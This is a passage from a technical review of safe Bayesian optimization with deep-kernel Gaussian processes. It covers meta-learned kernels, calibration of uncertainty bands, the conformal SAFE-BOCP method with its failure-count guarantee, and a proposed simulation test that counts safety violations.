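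The new system started with five random readings. Within ten trials, the deep kernel's median gap from the best possible performance across 100 repetitions was about a hundredth of an ordinary GP's. However, Chakrabarty assumed that every system was stable at every allowed setting, so the optimizer had no unsafe settings to avoid. Chakrabarty also assumed that performance varies smoothly enough for standard kernels to approximate it well, which makes an abrupt drop in performance unlikely.

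Keeping every kernel parameter fixed is a strong assumption. *Meta-learning Adaptive Deep Kernel Gaussian Processes for Molecular Property Prediction* points out that all tasks must then have the same noise level, amplitude and lengthscale. The paper's method, ADKF-IFT, shares the network between tasks but refits the GP's few parameters for each one. During training, it adjusts the network so that the refitted GP predicts held-out readings as well as possible on average.

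ADKF-IFT was trained on 4,938 tasks of predicting the activity of molecules against a protein. On 157 new tasks of the same kind, it classified molecules better than every competing method, including deep kernels trained on a single task and deep kernels with all parameters shared. Refitting the GP's parameters only after training did not help, so the network has to learn features that suit the later refitting.

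The advantage was less consistent on four design problems outside the training collection. The table compares the learned features with a molecular fingerprint, a fixed list of structural features that requires no training. Each value is an average negative log likelihood on held-out molecules, so lower is better.

| Problem | Fingerprint | ADKF-IFT features |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular docking | 1.138 | 1.137 |
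| Antibiotic discovery | 1.669 | 1.496 |
| Antiviral drug design | 4.601 | 4.781 |
| Material design | 1.091 | 0.996 |

The learned features clearly helped on two problems, made no difference on a third and did worse on the antiviral problem. An engineer with a new machine would not know in advance which result to expect.

Refitting the GP's parameters is also risky on a plateau, where constant readings favour a very long lengthscale. A longer lengthscale cancels the stretching that the network learned from other machines, even if that stretching is exactly at the new machine's cliff. Chakrabarty noticed that refitting improved optimization but kept the parameters fixed to save computation. A safe learner would often be more cautious with fixed parameters, as long as the earlier systems included steep boundaries in similar places.

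### Learning to calibrate the error band

Data from other tasks can also help correct the width of the error band. In *Meta-Learning to Calibrate Gaussian Processes with Deep Kernels for Regression Uncertainty Estimation*, Iwata and Kumagai (2023) pass the GP's predicted probabilities through an adjustable curve. The model sets this curve from the new task's readings, and it is trained on earlier tasks to produce curves that also suit held-out readings.

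Calibration error here is the average gap between a predicted probability and the observed frequency. For example, if the predicted chance of a reading falling below a certain level is 30 per cent, then 30 per cent of readings should fall below it. The table shows the results with 30 readings per new task. All three models, including the ordinary GP with its squared exponential kernel, learned from earlier tasks.

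| Data | Ordinary GP | Deep kernel | Deep kernel with learned correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat and moisture | 0.145 | 0.144 | 0.086 |
| Temperature | 0.114 | 0.116 | 0.082 |
| School exams | 0.056 | 0.060 | 0.059 |
| Grocery sales | 0.183 | 0.183 | 0.081 |
| Product sales | 0.102 | 0.099 | 0.076 |

The uncorrected deep kernel was about as well calibrated as the ordinary GP on all five data sets. Deep kernels trained on a single small data set are severely overconfident, so this result suggests that training on many tasks with held-out readings prevents much of the overconfidence. The correction reduced the error on every data set, though only slightly on the school exams.

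A confidence band that is well calibrated on average can still be unsafe where the function changes steeply. If a steep strip covers 5 per cent of the inputs, a 95 per cent interval could miss the true value everywhere in the strip, contain it everywhere else and still have exactly the right coverage overall. The correction can also narrow the band, as it did in the researchers' own example, where the uncorrected intervals were generally too wide. The researchers expect their training to improve results on new tasks drawn from the same distribution as the earlier ones, and they leave calibration at individual inputs for future work.

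### Adjusting the margin by counting failures

Another approach does not rely on the kernel being right. SAFE-BOCP, the algorithm in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, uses past failures to correct its error band. With noise-free readings, its running score s and the multiplier c follow

s(t+1) = s(t) + η(e(t) − a) and c = Φ⁻¹((1 + s)/2).

Here e(t) is 1 if trial t failed and 0 if it was safe, η sets the size of the adjustment, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the Gaussian distribution function. The constant a depends on the tolerated failure rate and the length of the run. In the second formula, any s below 0 counts as 0 and any s above 1 as 1.

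When the score s reaches 1, c becomes infinite, and the learner may test only the settings that the user knew to be safe at the start. The score therefore cannot rise much above 1. Each failure raises the score by a fixed amount and each safe trial lowers it by a fixed amount, so this bound also limits the number of failures. The argument does not depend on the kernel, so the guarantee would hold for a deep kernel even if its features had collapsed.

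The paper's tests used squared exponential and linear kernels. In the test where SafeOpt made many unsafe trials because its lengthscale was three times too long, SAFE-BOCP used the same lengthscale with a tolerated failure rate of 30 per cent. Its failure rate stayed below that limit throughout, and it reached 97.5 per cent of the best possible performance by trial 20, while SafeOpt levelled off at 94.5 per cent by trial 25. In a simulated chemical reactor with noisy readings, SAFE-BOCP met its safety target at every noise level, while SafeOpt met its own target only when the noise was large enough to widen its band.

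A guarantee that assumes nothing about the safety function has to allow a share of trials to fail. Without such assumptions, every untested setting might be unsafe, so a learner that must never fail could never leave its initial safe settings. The guarantee also does not limit the severity of failures, which may matter more than their number. With a tolerance of 10 per cent, a run of 20 trials could include two crashes, and the first might destroy the machine.

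On a plateau, a series of safe trials can remove the margin altogether. In a run of 20 trials with a tolerance of 10 per cent, η = 2 (as in most of the paper's experiments) and a starting multiplier of 2, the multiplier falls to 0.58 after five safe trials and to zero after ten. At zero, uncertainty no longer affects the rule, which certifies every setting with a predicted mean of at least zero. In the earlier example of ten readings on a plateau, the predicted mean at the unsafe point x = 0.3 was positive under all five kernels, so the rule would certify that point even under the kernels with a short lengthscale at the cliff.

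One failure then raises the score so much that the learner must stay at its original safe settings for the rest of the run. It could not use what it learned about the boundary from the failure.

The version of the method for noisy readings counts a trial as a failure unless the reading exceeds zero by a sufficient margin, because a noisy reading above zero may come from an unsafe setting. For 25 trials and 90 per cent confidence that the failure rate stays within the tolerance, the margin is about 2.6 standard deviations of the noise.

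### Exploration without a safety constraint

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* uses a deep kernel's uncertainty to reward the agent for actions from which it expects to learn most about its environment. The agent therefore seeks out high uncertainty, whereas a safe learner avoids settings where it is too uncertain.

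One experiment used a chain of 50 states, with a tiny reward at one end and a large one at the other. The agent started next to the tiny reward, so it had to explore almost the whole chain to find the large one. The experiment compared a GP, a deep kernel and an ensemble of neural networks as models of the environment. The GP and the deep kernel did only slightly better than the ensemble in both the share of states visited and total reward.

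No state in this chain was unsafe, so an overconfident kernel that made the agent neglect unfamiliar states would have reduced its reward but caused no damage. The experiment therefore shows that a deep kernel's uncertainty can guide exploration, but not that its error band is wide enough to prevent a crash. Majumdar and colleagues include safety in reinforcement learning and report no loss of reward on several control problems, but their kernel does not use a neural network's features.

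### The missing count of violations

Each of the closest comparisons lacks one part of the test. Reed and colleagues compare deep and stationary kernels on control tasks with unsafe regions, but they measure how much of the state space each model can provide guarantees for, not how often each controller fails. Rothfuss and colleagues found no loss of safety with priors learned from earlier tasks, but they tuned those priors specifically to give reliable intervals. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* notes that Rothfuss and colleagues' approach has no formal safety guarantee.

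A direct test would not be hard to run in simulation. Two safe learners, one with a deep kernel and one with a stationary kernel, would start from the same safe setting and use the same multiplier and number of trials. Both would run on the same functions, some with a plateau and a cliff. Researchers would count each learner's unsafe trials and measure how much of the safe region it certified, since a learner that never leaves its starting point also has no violations. They would need to test the deep kernel with and without pre-training on related functions, because its calibration appears to depend heavily on pre-training.
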